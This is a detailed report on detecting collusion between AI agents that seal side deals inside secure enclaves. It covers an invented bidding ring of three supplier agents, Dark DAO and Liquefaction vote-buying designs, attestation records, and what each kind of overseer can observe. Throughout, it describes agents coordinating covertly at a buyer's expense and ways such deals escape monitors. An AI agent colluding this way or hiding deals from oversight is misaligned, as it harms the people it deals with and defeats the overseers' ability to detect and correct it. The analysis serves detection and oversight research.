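# Detecting collusion between AI agents when the deal is sealed in a secure enclave

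## How agents can seal a side deal, and what stays visible

AI agents are software systems, most now built on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or company, such as comparing products, negotiating terms, submitting bids and making payments. Agents that work for different owners increasingly deal with one another directly, and sometimes they can earn more by cooperating when they ought to compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, with price-fixing by firms as the classic example.

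Agents can make a side deal much harder to discover by striking it inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a region of a computer chip that runs code the machine's operator cannot read or alter. An overseer, meaning anyone who tries to detect the deal from outside, cannot read its terms and has to rely on the traces left by setting up the enclave, funding the deal and acting on it.

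### Enclaves and remote attestation

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor usually has to work on plain data, and whoever controls the machine can read it then. An enclave protects data while it is being processed. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry body, defines an enclave as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use, or change the code. These parties can include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the hardware. The host, the party that runs the machine, therefore supplies power and a network connection but cannot look inside.

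Several chip makers sell the technology. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of one application, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where large language models usually run (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). Some agents already use it. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agents on blockchains, describes an agent framework, Eliza, that works with enclaves from the provider Phala Network. A side deal needs only a small program in an enclave to apply the agreed rules, and the agents themselves can run outside it.

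Agents that distrust each other need assurance about what the hidden program does, as well as secrecy. Remote attestation provides it. An agent sends the enclave a random challenge. A trusted component of the chip computes a hash of the program's code, a short string called the measurement, and signs it together with the challenge, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The agent then checks the signature, confirms that the reply contains its own challenge (which rules out a replayed answer), and compares the measurement with the value it expects. In the standard architecture, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a separate verifier appraises the evidence for the agent, so a third party may learn that the check took place.

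A successful check proves that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave at that moment, but not what the program is for. If the agents' owners have read the source code and computed its hash themselves, the agents know exactly which program the measurement identifies. Anyone else sees a string of characters and can't recover the code from it. The agents can use different brands of chip. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes a protocol called CrossGuard that lets Intel and AMD enclaves attest to each other.

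Together the two techniques fix an old weakness of cartels. Each member earns the most by undercutting the others while they keep to the agreed price, and courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements. The members therefore lack what Hammond and colleagues call a credible commitment, a course of action that an actor can abandon only at significant cost, if at all, and that others believe it will follow. A smart contract, a program that executes automatically on a blockchain, could provide one, but anyone can inspect the contract on an ordinary public blockchain, whereas an enclave can provide the commitment in secret.

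*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes an honest version of such a deal in a game-theoretic model. An inventor cannot easily sell an idea without showing it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. To solve this, each side sends an agent into an enclave. The buyer's agent carries a capped budget, the seller's agent discloses the invention, and the two bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either refuses, it deletes the session. In the model, this allows a sale that distrust would have blocked. The mechanism would work for things other than inventions, and rival suppliers could use it to fix prices.

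### An invented example: six suppliers and a ring of three

Suppose a buyer awards supply contracts to the lowest sealed bid, with a price ceiling of $100,000. Six suppliers compete, each through its own AI agent. Three of them, A, B and C, form a ring.

The three agents' owners read the source code of a small program and compute its hash. A host starts the program in an enclave, and each agent checks it by remote attestation. Each agent then pays a deposit, say $30,000, into an account whose signing key exists only inside the enclave. (Key encumbrance means holding a key so that its nominal owner can use it only as a program allows. *Liquefaction* (2024) traces the enclave form to a scheme for bribing blockchain voters.) Before each round, the program names the member whose turn it is to win, and the other two bid higher. If a member bids out of turn, the program gives that member's deposit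 to the other two. An extra contract might bring $10,000 in profit, a third of the deposit the member would lose.

The program needs reliable information about the bids. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that smart contracts are useless without a reliable digital link to the facts an agreement depends on. The same is true of code in an enclave. A buyer that publishes digitally signed results after every round provides that link without meaning to. If the buyer doesn't publish signed results, the members could let the enclave submit their bids for them.

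Suppliers D, E and F don't know about the arrangement and keep bidding against everyone, so the ring can't push the price to the ceiling. The buyer pays $2,000 more per contract on average, or $200,000 over a hundred contracts. No single bid looks odd, and the three agents' messages to the buyer are all ordinary business correspondence.

This last point distinguishes enclave deals from the better-studied case in which agents hide messages in innocuous-looking text. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the monitor can decrypt any encryption the agents use, which is no longer true when they use an enclave. The overseer of the supplier auction may know that an encrypted channel exists and who is using it. But reading the agents' public messages more closely, or paraphrasing them to destroy a hidden code, would neither reveal nor disrupt the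 deal, because those messages contain no part of it.

The seal does have limits. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes long, invasive physical attacks on the chip from what enclaves protect against, and warns that power use or timing can leak what an enclave is computing. Nor does an enclave prevent the host from switching the machine off. Stephenson and colleagues treat the risk of a break-in as a matter of incentives. In their model the parties split the secret among several enclave providers, so that *k* of them must conspire to recover it. If *p* is the chance of catching any one of them and *C* the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

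*k* · *C* · (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With one provider, a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, the threshold is $250,000. With three providers, it rises to about $2.9 million. The ring's $200,000 is below both. But the calculation assumes a provider tempted by profit, and a host that breaks in on a regulator's orders would presumably face no penalty.

### The same tools in honest use

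Much of the research on cooperation between AI agents recommends building commitment devices of this kind. Chan and colleagues want them so that agents can jointly fund projects or agree to avoid risky activities as long as others do too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, lists them among its preventive controls.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives an example of an honest deal. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Both sides use remote attestation to check the sandbox that will enforce their contract. The sandbox holds €300 in escrow and releases it to the agency only if a machine-checked proof shows that the bookings and the visa are in place. Otherwise, the family gets a refund. This deal would look much like the arrangement between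 A, B and C to someone who sees only an attestation, a deposit and a later payout.

Hammond and colleagues therefore call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", though the harms they describe in that discussion are mostly threats and extortion. Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, mention collusion explicitly and give bidders in an auction as one example. They also ask whether commitments that bind several parties at once, as legal contracts do, might favour cooperation over coercion. Even if they do, this distinction would not rule out cartels, which also bind several parties at once. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue for using privacy technology when agents form contracts with each other, but grant that collusion remains a risk even when agents take turns as mediator. Because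 sealed agreements can also serve legitimate cooperation, an overseer cannot treat one as suspect merely because it is sealed.

### What each overseer can observe

Overseers can still observe attestation traffic, payments and escrow, correlated behaviour, and outcomes, but how much of each they see depends on their position. An outsider has only public information. The marketplace runs the auction, the host runs the machine with the enclave, and a regulator with legal powers can compel the others to hand over records.

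| | Outsider | Marketplace | Host | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation traffic | Only evidence that someone posts publicly | Only evidence that agents present to it | Enclave launches; timing and addresses of connections | Records held by hosts and verifiers |
| Payments and escrow | Transfers on public blockchains, usually without names | Payments for the contracts themselves | At most, connections to payment services | Bank and exchange records, with names |
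| Correlated behaviour | Published bids or winners | Every bid and its timing | Bursts of enclave activity around each round | Bids from several marketplaces |
| Outcomes | Published prices | All prices and losing bids | Nothing | Prices together with suppliers' cost records |

Attestation traffic is the visible trace closest to the deal itself, but it is weak evidence because honest firms produce it too. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations already used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. The traffic is stronger evidence if it connects the agents of three competitors to the same enclave shortly before a series of auctions, though the competitors might still be sharing a logistics service. A regulator can also order the suppliers to produce the program, then compute its hash and compare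 it with the measurement in an attestation record.

Money is harder for the ring to do without, because deposits deter cheating only if members actually pay them. But the ring may move very little money. Members who take turns winning don't need to pay each other, and if the penalty deters cheating, the program never has to impose it. An observer might see only three deposits at the start and three refunds a year later.

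The marketplace has the best view of behaviour. It can see that A, B and C never bid low in the same round, or that wins rotate among them more regularly than chance would produce. Such patterns can have innocent causes. Three suppliers whose agents run on the same language model may react alike to the same news, and Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can correlate two agents' decisions without any explicit communication. The patterns may also reflect tacit collusion, which is joint restraint without an agreement. The marketplace can also miss real collusion. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn that agents can coordinate in ways that look benign even to someone who observes all their communication.

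A ring that never affects outcomes does the buyer little harm. To use outcomes as evidence, an overseer needs a competitive baseline, meaning the prices and conduct to expect if the agents had no deal. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), which compares detection methods, rates a test based on behaviour and its results as strong where coordination visibly distorts outcomes and weaker where it barely changes them. The ring's $2,000 overcharge is small enough to be hard to detect at first. If competitive winning bids have a standard deviation of $8,000, their average over 16 contracts has a standard error of $2,000, as large as the overcharge. The error falls to $1,000 after 64 contracts and $500 after 256. These figures assume that the overseer knows the baseline exactly, which it rarely will when the suppliers' costs are changing.

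A test's true-positive rate is the share of guilty cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. The share of its alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how rare collusion is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a ring, and a test has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It would flag 18 of the 20 rings and 49 of the 980 honest markets, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about ten honest markets, and nearly two in three alarms would be real. A crude test that flagged every market in which suppliers use enclaves would always catch A, B and C, but its false-positive rate would equal the share of honest markets in which suppliers use enclaves.

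## Dark DAOs and Liquefaction: vote buying inside an enclave

The most fully developed design for collusion through an enclave is a scheme for buying votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These groups keep their rules and treasuries in smart contracts and make decisions by vote, usually with one vote per token held. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2023) puts the combined value of DAO treasuries at more than $17 billion.

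The scheme's designers had human voters in mind, but AI agents have begun to vote too. Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes a small platform, Event Horizon, where agents can cast votes for their owners within preset limits. The scheme also works on any signing key, including those that the agents of suppliers A, B and C might use to sign their bids.

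### The 2018 proposal

Buying votes in a political election is usually difficult because it is a crime, a secret ballot lets the voter take the money and vote the other way, and the voter can't be sure of getting paid. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels argued in *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, published on the research blog Hacking Distributed, that blockchains remove most of these obstacles. Anyone can check how an account voted, and a smart contract can pay automatically when the account votes as agreed. They wrote a working contract of this kind that operates in the open. This is a drawback for the buyer, because anyone can probably count the purchased votes afterwards, and the people who run the blockchain may try to block the contract.

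Daian and his co-authors then described a hidden version, which they called a Dark DAO. Each seller runs a wallet inside an enclave, and the wallet proves by remote attestation that it will vote as the buyer wishes. The buyer's side also runs in enclaves, which prove that the sellers will be paid. The list of members and the running total of pledged votes stay inside the enclaves. They wrote that potentially nobody, not even the cartel's creator, could learn how many people had joined, how much money they had pledged or exactly what the program would do.

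Such a cartel could recruit quietly and act only once it controlled enough votes, so a failed attempt might leave nothing to find. It could also send its members signals that they can verify but could have forged themselves, so a leaked signal would prove nothing. The operators might buy votes for the side they oppose, to discredit an election they expect to lose. An overseer who discovered a Dark DAO would therefore still not know who was behind it.

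This was only a design. According to the post, Intel would have to license the software before it could run on SGX, which was unlikely for malicious code, and side channels or a hidden flaw in the wallet could expose the scheme. Five years later, Austgen and colleagues avoided the licensing problem by building on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose nodes already run smart contracts in SGX enclaves.

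### How a vote changes hands

Austgen and colleagues define a Dark DAO by three properties. Opacity means nobody looking at the blockchain can tell the participants from other voters or count them. Fair exchange means the seller gets the agreed payment if and only if the buyer gets the agreed vote. Bounded scope means the seller gives up only that vote and the agreed costs, and can still use the account for everything else.

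The prototype works with Snapshot, a voting platform that hosted more than 28,000 DAO pages at the time. A ballot on Snapshot is a signed message, and the voter can replace it until the poll closes. A seller can therefore take payment for a "yes" and later change it to a "no". To prevent this, the buyer needs control of the voting key, but no sensible seller would hand it over, because the same key controls the seller's tokens.

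Key encumbrance avoids this conflict. The enclave program that generated the key lets the buyer use it only for the purchased vote and the owner use it for everything else. The owner sends instructions from a second, ordinary account.

In 2024 much the same team turned this idea into *Liquefaction*, a general-purpose wallet that can rent out or share almost anything a key controls. When someone sells a vote through the wallet, a single transaction passes the seller's right to vote on one proposal to the buyer's contract, which checks that the account has voting power and sets the payment aside for the seller to claim. If any step fails, none takes effect, so neither side has to go first and trust the other.

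From then on the wallet will not sign the seller's own ballot on that proposal. In general, only one party controls a given asset at any time, and the owner cannot take it back before the agreed period ends. This also stops a seller from selling the same vote twice. Each party sees only its own part of the wallet's rules, so a buyer learns nothing about other buyers.

The designers had to prevent a seller from signing a contrary ballot before the sale and submitting it afterwards. Signing in advance is impractical on Snapshot because each ballot contains a hash of the proposal's exact text and creation time, which the seller can't predict before the proposal exists.

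The running costs are too small to deter anyone. At October 2023 prices, a seller paid $0.00328, about a third of a cent, to create an encumbered account, place it under the voting rules, sell one vote and claim the payment. Each further sale cost $0.0013. The buyer's side paid about two cents to deploy its contracts, plus the bribes.

Encumbrance also lets members lend each other assets without trusting each other. Some voting systems limit large holders by counting the square root of each person's tokens, so someone with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. Austgen and colleagues show that such a holder could place four tokens with each of 63 bribed voters and keep four. The 64 accounts would then have a combined weight of 64 × 2 = 128, eight times as much. The enclave ensures the voters obey and return the tokens. Checking identities doesn't help, since all 64 people are real. A marketplace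 that caps how many contracts one supplier may win could face a similar problem.

The most important consequence for the ring of A, B and C is that it may not need deposits to discourage members from bidding out of turn. If the enclave holds the only key with which a member can bid, the member cannot bid out of turn. An overseer who watches for escrow payments would then see none. The comparison with voting is imperfect, because a vote belongs to whichever key holds the tokens, while a supplier might open a second account with the marketplace or telephone the buyer.

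### What stays visible

Both prototypes assume an idealised enclave, with no side channels or hardware setup mistakes, and a host blockchain that executes programs correctly and stays online. Even under these assumptions, an outsider can see several things.

Sapphire encrypts the contents of contracts, but it publishes the sender and recipient of every transaction. Anyone who knows which contract runs the scheme can therefore see which accounts deal with it directly. These are the accounts from which owners send their instructions. The votes come from the encumbered accounts, and the blockchain contains no direct link between the two. Counting the first group gives only a rough idea of how many people take part, since one person can open many accounts. (Sapphire also keeps its stored data outside the enclave, so hosts can observe access patterns.)

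The scheme also has to attract sellers, so it publishes the size of the bribes on offer. An overseer can add these up, but the total is only an upper bound, because nobody outside knows how many offers were accepted.

Leaks through timing are harder to judge. Someone who watches the network can see when messages reach Sapphire and compare those times with when votes appear or tokens move. Austgen and colleagues exclude this analysis from their model, as does *Liquefaction*, and both suggest random delays as a defence. But a ballot has to arrive before the poll closes and a bid before its deadline, which limits how long the program can wait. Neither team measured how much an observer could learn this way, so the claim of opacity is untested against timing analysis.

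### Posing as a buyer

An investigator can learn more by joining the market and posing as a buyer. The buyer receives a signed ballot to cast a purchased vote, and this ballot reveals the seller's voting address and the number of votes behind it. Posing as a seller reveals little new information because the offers are already public.

Buying votes to identify the sellers is expensive. Suppose 200 sellers hold 20 million votes between them and charge $500 per million, close to what one open market has charged. An investigator who wants every seller's address has to buy all the votes, for $10,000. This protects the current vote, because the investigator controls the ballots and can cast them harmlessly. But tokens are interchangeable, and the sellers can move theirs to new addresses before the next proposal. A token transfer on Ethereum cost about $1.42 in October 2023, so all 200 could do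 this for under $300. The investigator then has to buy the votes again, spending $200,000 over 20 proposals.

All of that money goes to the sellers. A real briber buys votes only when a decision is worth influencing, but this investigator buys every time, which makes vote selling a steady income and would give more holders a reason to join. Austgen and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, because the investigation subsidises the market it is meant to expose. Bidding by the investigator may also push up the price for real bribers, but only a rich organisation could rely on this.

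Buying a small sample of votes is cheaper and enough to prove that the market exists. Two samples might also give a rough estimate of its size. If an investigator buys from 20 addresses on one proposal and 20 on the next, and two addresses appear both times, the total is probably near 20 × 20 / 2 = 200. This estimate assumes that sellers respond at random and keep the same addresses, but a cautious seller would change addresses.

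In later versions, the enclave could in principle submit the ballot itself, so the buyer would never see it. Sapphire couldn't easily do this in 2023, but Austgen and colleagues expected that other enclave systems could. *Liquefaction* adds that the vote stays hidden only if there are enough other votes to conceal it and its timing doesn't reveal it.

An investigator posing as a customer may also struggle to convince anyone else. A wallet that rents out an asset has to prove to a prospective customer that it controls the asset. It can use a designated-verifier proof, which persuades only that customer because the customer could have forged it. An investigator might make the proof convincing to others by keeping the forging key in an enclave, where nobody could have used it to forge. *Liquefaction* also proposes a counter to this, in which the wallet shows nothing until the customer gives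 a complete-knowledge proof that they hold the key outright.

False buyers are useful against collusion that works as an open-ended market, but a small group whose members already know each other can avoid them. A ring of three suppliers, for example, doesn't need to recruit strangers or publish offers, so an investigator has nothing to buy. At most, the investigator could pose as another supplier and wait for an invitation.

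### The Lite version

To sell a vote through the basic prototype, the holder has to set up an encumbered account, manage tokens through it, and find and accept offers. An AI agent could probably handle these steps, but many people wouldn't bother. Austgen and colleagues therefore built a second version, Dark DAO Lite, which is easier to use but less secret.

A few skilled users deposit DAO tokens at addresses that the enclave program controls and receive substitute tokens in return. A substitute token carries the ownership rights of the original and a share of the bribe income, but no vote. Anyone can trade it on an ordinary exchange. The program pools the votes and auctions them to bribers for each proposal.

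The number of substitute tokens in circulation is public and corresponds to the number of votes in the pool, so anyone can learn the cartel's size, which the basic version hides. The program could in principle issue fake tokens to obscure this number, but the prototype does not.

Redemption can also reveal the addresses. Substitute tokens are interchangeable, so a person who redeems one may receive a token that someone else deposited, sent directly from the address that held it. Suppose members deposit one token at a time and the program returns the latest deposit first. An investigator can deposit a token, wait for another member to do the same, and then redeem. The returned token comes from the other member's deposit address, so the investigator learns that this address is part of the cartel. The investigator can then repeat the process to find the next member's address.

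The fees that Austgen and colleagues report add up to about $7.80 per round trip at October 2023 prices, so exposing 1,000 deposits this way would have cost roughly $7,800. Unlike the false buyer, this investigator gets the tokens back and pays no bribes. The actual prototype returns the oldest deposit first. That order, combined with a minimum holding period, would force an investigator to tie up far more tokens.

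An investigator may be able to get the addresses of every account in the pool even more cheaply by starting an auction for an invented proposal. The prototype does not check that the proposal exists, and the winner of an auction receives signed votes from every account, which reveal the addresses. Nobody else would have a reason to bid, so the investigator would presumably win the full list for very little. The designers knew of this leak and discuss a more private alternative.

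These weaknesses come from making membership easy to buy and sell. They would help an overseer against a mass scheme with thousands of casual members, but A, B and C don't need tradable shares in their ring.

### Open vote markets

Some buyers of DAO votes use a public marketplace, LobbyFi, which Colebrander and Nave examine. Token holders lend LobbyFi their voting power in return for income, and it offers the combined block for each proposal at a fixed price or by auction. If an auction doesn't reach the minimum price, the block abstains. LobbyFi's staff decide which proposals to list and what to charge. They told Colebrander and Nave that they usually ask for about 1% of what an identifiable beneficiary stands to gain.

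In April 2025 a buyer paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election at Arbitrum, one of the larger DAOs. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so renting them for one election cost around 0.15% of their value. The buyer wanted to elect a particular candidate to a three-member oversight committee. In *DAO Discussion*, the Arbitrum Foundation called the purchase the first material example of someone paying a significant amount to influence an Arbitrum election.

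The sale was immediately public, while voting was still open. One participant in the discussion believed that other delegates had been able to respond, by shifting their votes to rival candidates, only because the sale was public. According to a post in *DAO Discussion*, the purchased votes lifted the candidate into the top five but not the top three.

Something similar happened in a later election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the system and veto proposals. In *Governance Security*, blockful, a firm that studies attacks on DAOs, announced that it had bought votes through LobbyFi for 1.4 ETH to demonstrate the danger. Delegates who had held back some of their votes used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it was not elected.

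Two elections can't show how the voting would have gone without the disclosure. Still, they suggest that a DAO would lose the chance to respond if the same purchases went through an enclave. Delegates wouldn't know about the purchases until the result was in, and perhaps not even then. One participant in the blockful discussion pointed out that a real attacker might not have warned anyone.

Several participants in *DAO Discussion* also warned that a ban would drive vote buying out of sight. The Foundation favoured discouraging the practice and penalising it where the evidence was indisputable. AGV, Arbitrum's gaming investment fund, has proposed a special procedure for its 2026 council elections that would apply if purchased votes decided who won a seat. Such rules can be applied only if someone knows about the purchase. If a ban moved sales from LobbyFi to a Dark DAO, detected purchases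 would fall even if actual purchases did not.

### Whether anyone has used a Dark DAO

There appear to be no public reports of a Dark DAO being caught influencing a real vote. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states that active marketplaces for bribing DAO voters exist, but that would be true even if all of them were open ones such as LobbyFi.

The technique has worked on a live network, however. In a demonstration for *Liquefaction*, Flashbots, a blockchain company, agreed to issue one of its staff credentials to an address whose key existed only inside an enclave. The credential was a soulbound token, which its holder is not supposed to be able to transfer. The wallet could have been upgraded to rent the credential out, but the researchers released the key to a real employee instead. The demonstration involved no vote, but it suggests that a credential meant to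 certify one AI agent could end up being used by another.

The lack of sightings is only weak evidence that no hidden schemes exist, because Dark DAOs are designed to avoid being seen. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a Dark DAO is active somewhere, and a 10% chance that an active one would be detected. Finding none should lower the first estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of detection were 90%, finding none would lower it to about 2%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate.

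A better reason to think that Dark DAOs are rare is that attackers have had little need for them. Austgen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the schemes "do not pose a current threat", because a few large holders decided most votes. Their model makes the reasoning explicit. If *T* is the total number of tokens, *q* the share that guarantees a win and *B* the number held by the briber's own bloc, the briber has to obtain another

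*q* · *T* − *B*

tokens' worth of votes. With 100 million tokens and a threshold of one half, a bloc of 40 million needs only 10 million more, which it might get from one or two large holders in a private conversation. A bloc of 5 million needs 45 million more. If small holders own most of the tokens, it may have to bribe thousands of people, and an automated market becomes useful. The danger therefore grows as a DAO spreads its tokens more widely.

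Low turnout makes secrecy even less necessary. Rekt's *BonkDAO* (2026) describes how an anonymous buyer paid $4.4 million on the open market in July 2026 for just over 1% of a DAO's circulating tokens, then voted itself a treasury worth about $19.3 million. Seven accounts decided the vote, while 18,000 members did not take part.

This reassurance doesn't apply to price-fixing. Suppliers that openly advertised a bidding ring would invite prosecution, so A, B and C have a strong reason to pay for secrecy. At 2023 prices, the enclave would have cost them a few cents.

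## Attestation records: what they show and who receives them

Before suppliers A, B and C trust an enclave with their bids, each agent must check which program the enclave runs. The check produces a signed record called a quote. Until April 2025, Intel ran an online service that received these quotes, so Intel could have noticed several firms checking the same program. The agents can now complete the whole check without telling Intel or AMD which program they are checking. An overseer who obtains a quote another way will usually learn little from it.

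### One attestation, step by step

Suppose A's agent connects to the ring's program, which runs in an Intel SGX enclave. The agent sends a random challenge. The program creates a new encryption key pair inside the enclave and hashes the public key together with the challenge. The processor puts this hash and the program's measurement into a report. A separate enclave, which Intel wrote for this purpose, signs the report, and the signed report is the quote.

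A's agent verifies the signature using a chain of certificates that ends with Intel's own key. It checks that Intel has not revoked the chip's key and that the firmware is up to date, and it compares the measurement with the one its owner computed. The hash shows that the public key belongs to this program. The agent and the enclave can then open an encrypted channel, through which the agent can send secrets such as credentials straight to the enclave, as Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* explains. The host carries this traffic but can't read it. (All of this assumes that nobody has extracted a chip's signing key, which would let them forge quotes.)

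Intel's documentation for its older service lists every field of a quote. The body is 432 bytes long and contains the measurement, a hash of the developer's signing key, the developer's product and version numbers, the security version of the processor, some settings, and 64 bytes that the program can set to any value. In this example, those 64 bytes hold the hash of the public key and the challenge.

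No field in the quote describes what the program does, lists the agents that connect to it, or gives a date. The challenge proves to A's agent that the quote is new, but an investigator who finds the quote a year later can't tell from it when the enclave produced it. To connect the quote with A, B and C, the investigator would need the host's connection logs or copies that the agents kept.

### What the chip makers receive

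Customers of Intel's older service registered with Intel and received an identifier, which became part of each quote. The customer sent the whole quote to Intel, which checked it and returned a signed and dated report. Intel verified only that the hardware was genuine and left the customer to check the program's identity. But the quote contained the program's measurement, so Intel received that along with the customer's identifier.

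Intel could not normally tell which chip had produced the quote, because each processor signed as a member of a group. If A, B and C had all used the service, three registered customers would have asked Intel about the same unfamiliar program. The ring could have avoided this by having one member obtain the signed report and show it to the other two.

Intel closed this service on 2 April 2025. Under the scheme that replaced it, each machine has its own certificate. A cloud company can download its machines' certificates, along with Intel's revocation lists and firmware data, and cache them locally. Intel's *Overview* of the caching software presents this as a way to attest enclaves without depending on Intel's services. A's agent can use the cached data to check the quote itself. Intel then knows that the machine exists, but not which programs run on it, when they run or who checks them.

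A quote can therefore identify the machine more precisely than before, but Intel no longer needs to see it. Intel still offers an optional online verifier, Trust Authority, which receives the whole quote.

AMD's arrangement reveals even less about a particular deal. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a request for a certificate contains the chip's identifier and firmware versions, but nothing about the program. The certificate lasts seven years and customers can store it, so one request might cover thousands of attestations. Customers can also fetch certificates in advance for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet.

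Verifying Nvidia's graphics processors still depends on Nvidia. In the combined check that Intel (2026) describes, Trust Authority verifies the main processor's quote and forwards the graphics processor's evidence to Nvidia. A customer can verify this evidence locally instead, but the local verifier gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. According to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation service, the company collects IP addresses and each processor's unique identity.

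The measurements that Nvidia checks cover firmware, driver components and the state of the hardware, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service. They don't identify the agent's program. A bidding ring's small program also has little need for a graphics processor.

| Type of check | What the chip maker receives | Program's measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's older service, closed in April 2025 | The whole quote, with the customer's identifier | Yes |
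| Intel's current scheme, checked locally | Requests for certificates, often from a cloud company's cache | No |
| Intel Trust Authority, optional | The whole quote | Yes |
| AMD | The chip's identifier and firmware versions | No |
| Nvidia's online service | The graphics processor's identity and state, and an IP address | No |

A regulator who asked the chip makers for records would therefore be unlikely to find a ring that checked its quotes locally. The host and the suppliers themselves are better places to look.

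### Matching a measurement to a program

An overseer can only identify the code behind a measurement by guessing at programs, computing their hashes and looking for a match, because nobody can recover the code from the measurement itself. Changing a single number in the code produces a completely different hash. So if a regulator seized one ring's program, another ring could make a trivial change to the same program and the regulator would not recognise its measurement.

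Having the source code may not be enough either. Measurements depend on the compiled program, and two people who compile the same source can get slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. Developers can remove these differences to make a build reproducible, but this often takes a lot of work. *Attestable builds* (2025) offers another solution, in which an enclave compiles the code and produces evidence that a particular file came from a particular version of the source. A reader can check this evidence almost immediately, without repeating the build.

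The host is in a better position than other outsiders because it loads the program into the enclave, so it generally has a copy of whatever the measurement covers. But a program can load more code after the attestation. *Searching in TDX*, by Bakhtin, Erdmann and colleagues, describes an honest example from 2024. A trading firm wanted to run its bot on a machine that Flashbots controlled without revealing its strategy. Flashbots published a minimal system image, and the firm checked the image's measurement before uploading the bot over an encrypted connection.

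Anyone could read the code behind that measurement but could learn nothing from it about the trading strategy. A ring could hide its bidding rules in the same way, by starting a common image and loading the rules afterwards. Its members would need further proof that the right rules had been loaded, which the image could provide by sending each member a hash of the added code.

### BuilderNet: a joint program with published measurements

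BuilderNet is a useful contrast because its participants cooperate openly. On the Ethereum blockchain, specialist firms called block builders assemble pending transactions into blocks and bid to have their block chosen. The transactions that users, apps and traders send them are called order flow, and a builder with more of it can usually assemble a more valuable block.

BuilderNet started in November 2024 with three operators: Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind. Each ran a builder in an enclave and shared its order flow with the others. They also coordinate their bids, according to BuilderNet's home page, and return part of the proceeds to the people who supplied the transactions. In a reply to 82y31's *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, another forum user explained that every node receives every transaction and runs the same block-building logic.

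A, B and C also coordinate their bids, but they do it in secret. BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity*, by contrast, describes a public list of the measurements the network allows and a reproducible process for building the matching system images. Someone who wants to send a transaction can obtain a node's measurement, find it on the list, rebuild the image and confirm that the hashes match.

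This transparency matters because a dishonest builder is hard to catch. Trading firms, known as searchers, send builders their bids and the details of their trades, and a builder could copy a profitable trade instead of including the original. To the searcher, this looks the same as losing the auction. nuConstruct's *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility* models whether the fear of losing customers is enough to keep builders honest. If *m* is the one-time gain from cheating, measured in months of honest revenue, and *p* is the chance of detection, honesty pays only if

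*δ* ≥ *m* / (*m* + *p*),

where *δ* is the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. For Beaverbuild, nuConstruct estimates *m* at 2.7. With a 10% chance of detection, the company would have to value a dollar a year away at 65 cents or more. With a 1% chance, the figure rises to 96 cents, which would require unusual patience.

nuConstruct considers detection rates between 1% and 10% plausible, but did not measure them. It also found that searchers gave up only 12.3% of the value of their trades to BuilderNet, the lowest share for any major builder, and suggests that they no longer had to overbid to discourage copying. The mix of trades may explain some of this, and nuConstruct runs a trading bot itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, the model suggests why customers might want to verify a builder's program instead of relying on its reputation.

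BuilderNet is only partly transparent. According to BuilderNet's *Open-source software*, the version in use contains extra components that are not open source, including those for bidding and receiving order flow. Outsiders therefore can't see the code most relevant to how the builders coordinate their bids. They also can't use attestation to check the nodes for now because, according to a notice on BuilderNet's home page, the nodes are not running in enclaves while the network moves to a new security model, although some supporting services still are. These gaps matter because the network is large. Rated's *PBS Landscape* put its share of blocks at 29.9% in June 2026.

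### What an unknown measurement tells an overseer

If an overseer finds a measurement that matches no published program, it can conclude only that someone ran code it doesn't have. Honest firms produce such measurements constantly, because many programs are private and each update creates a new measurement.

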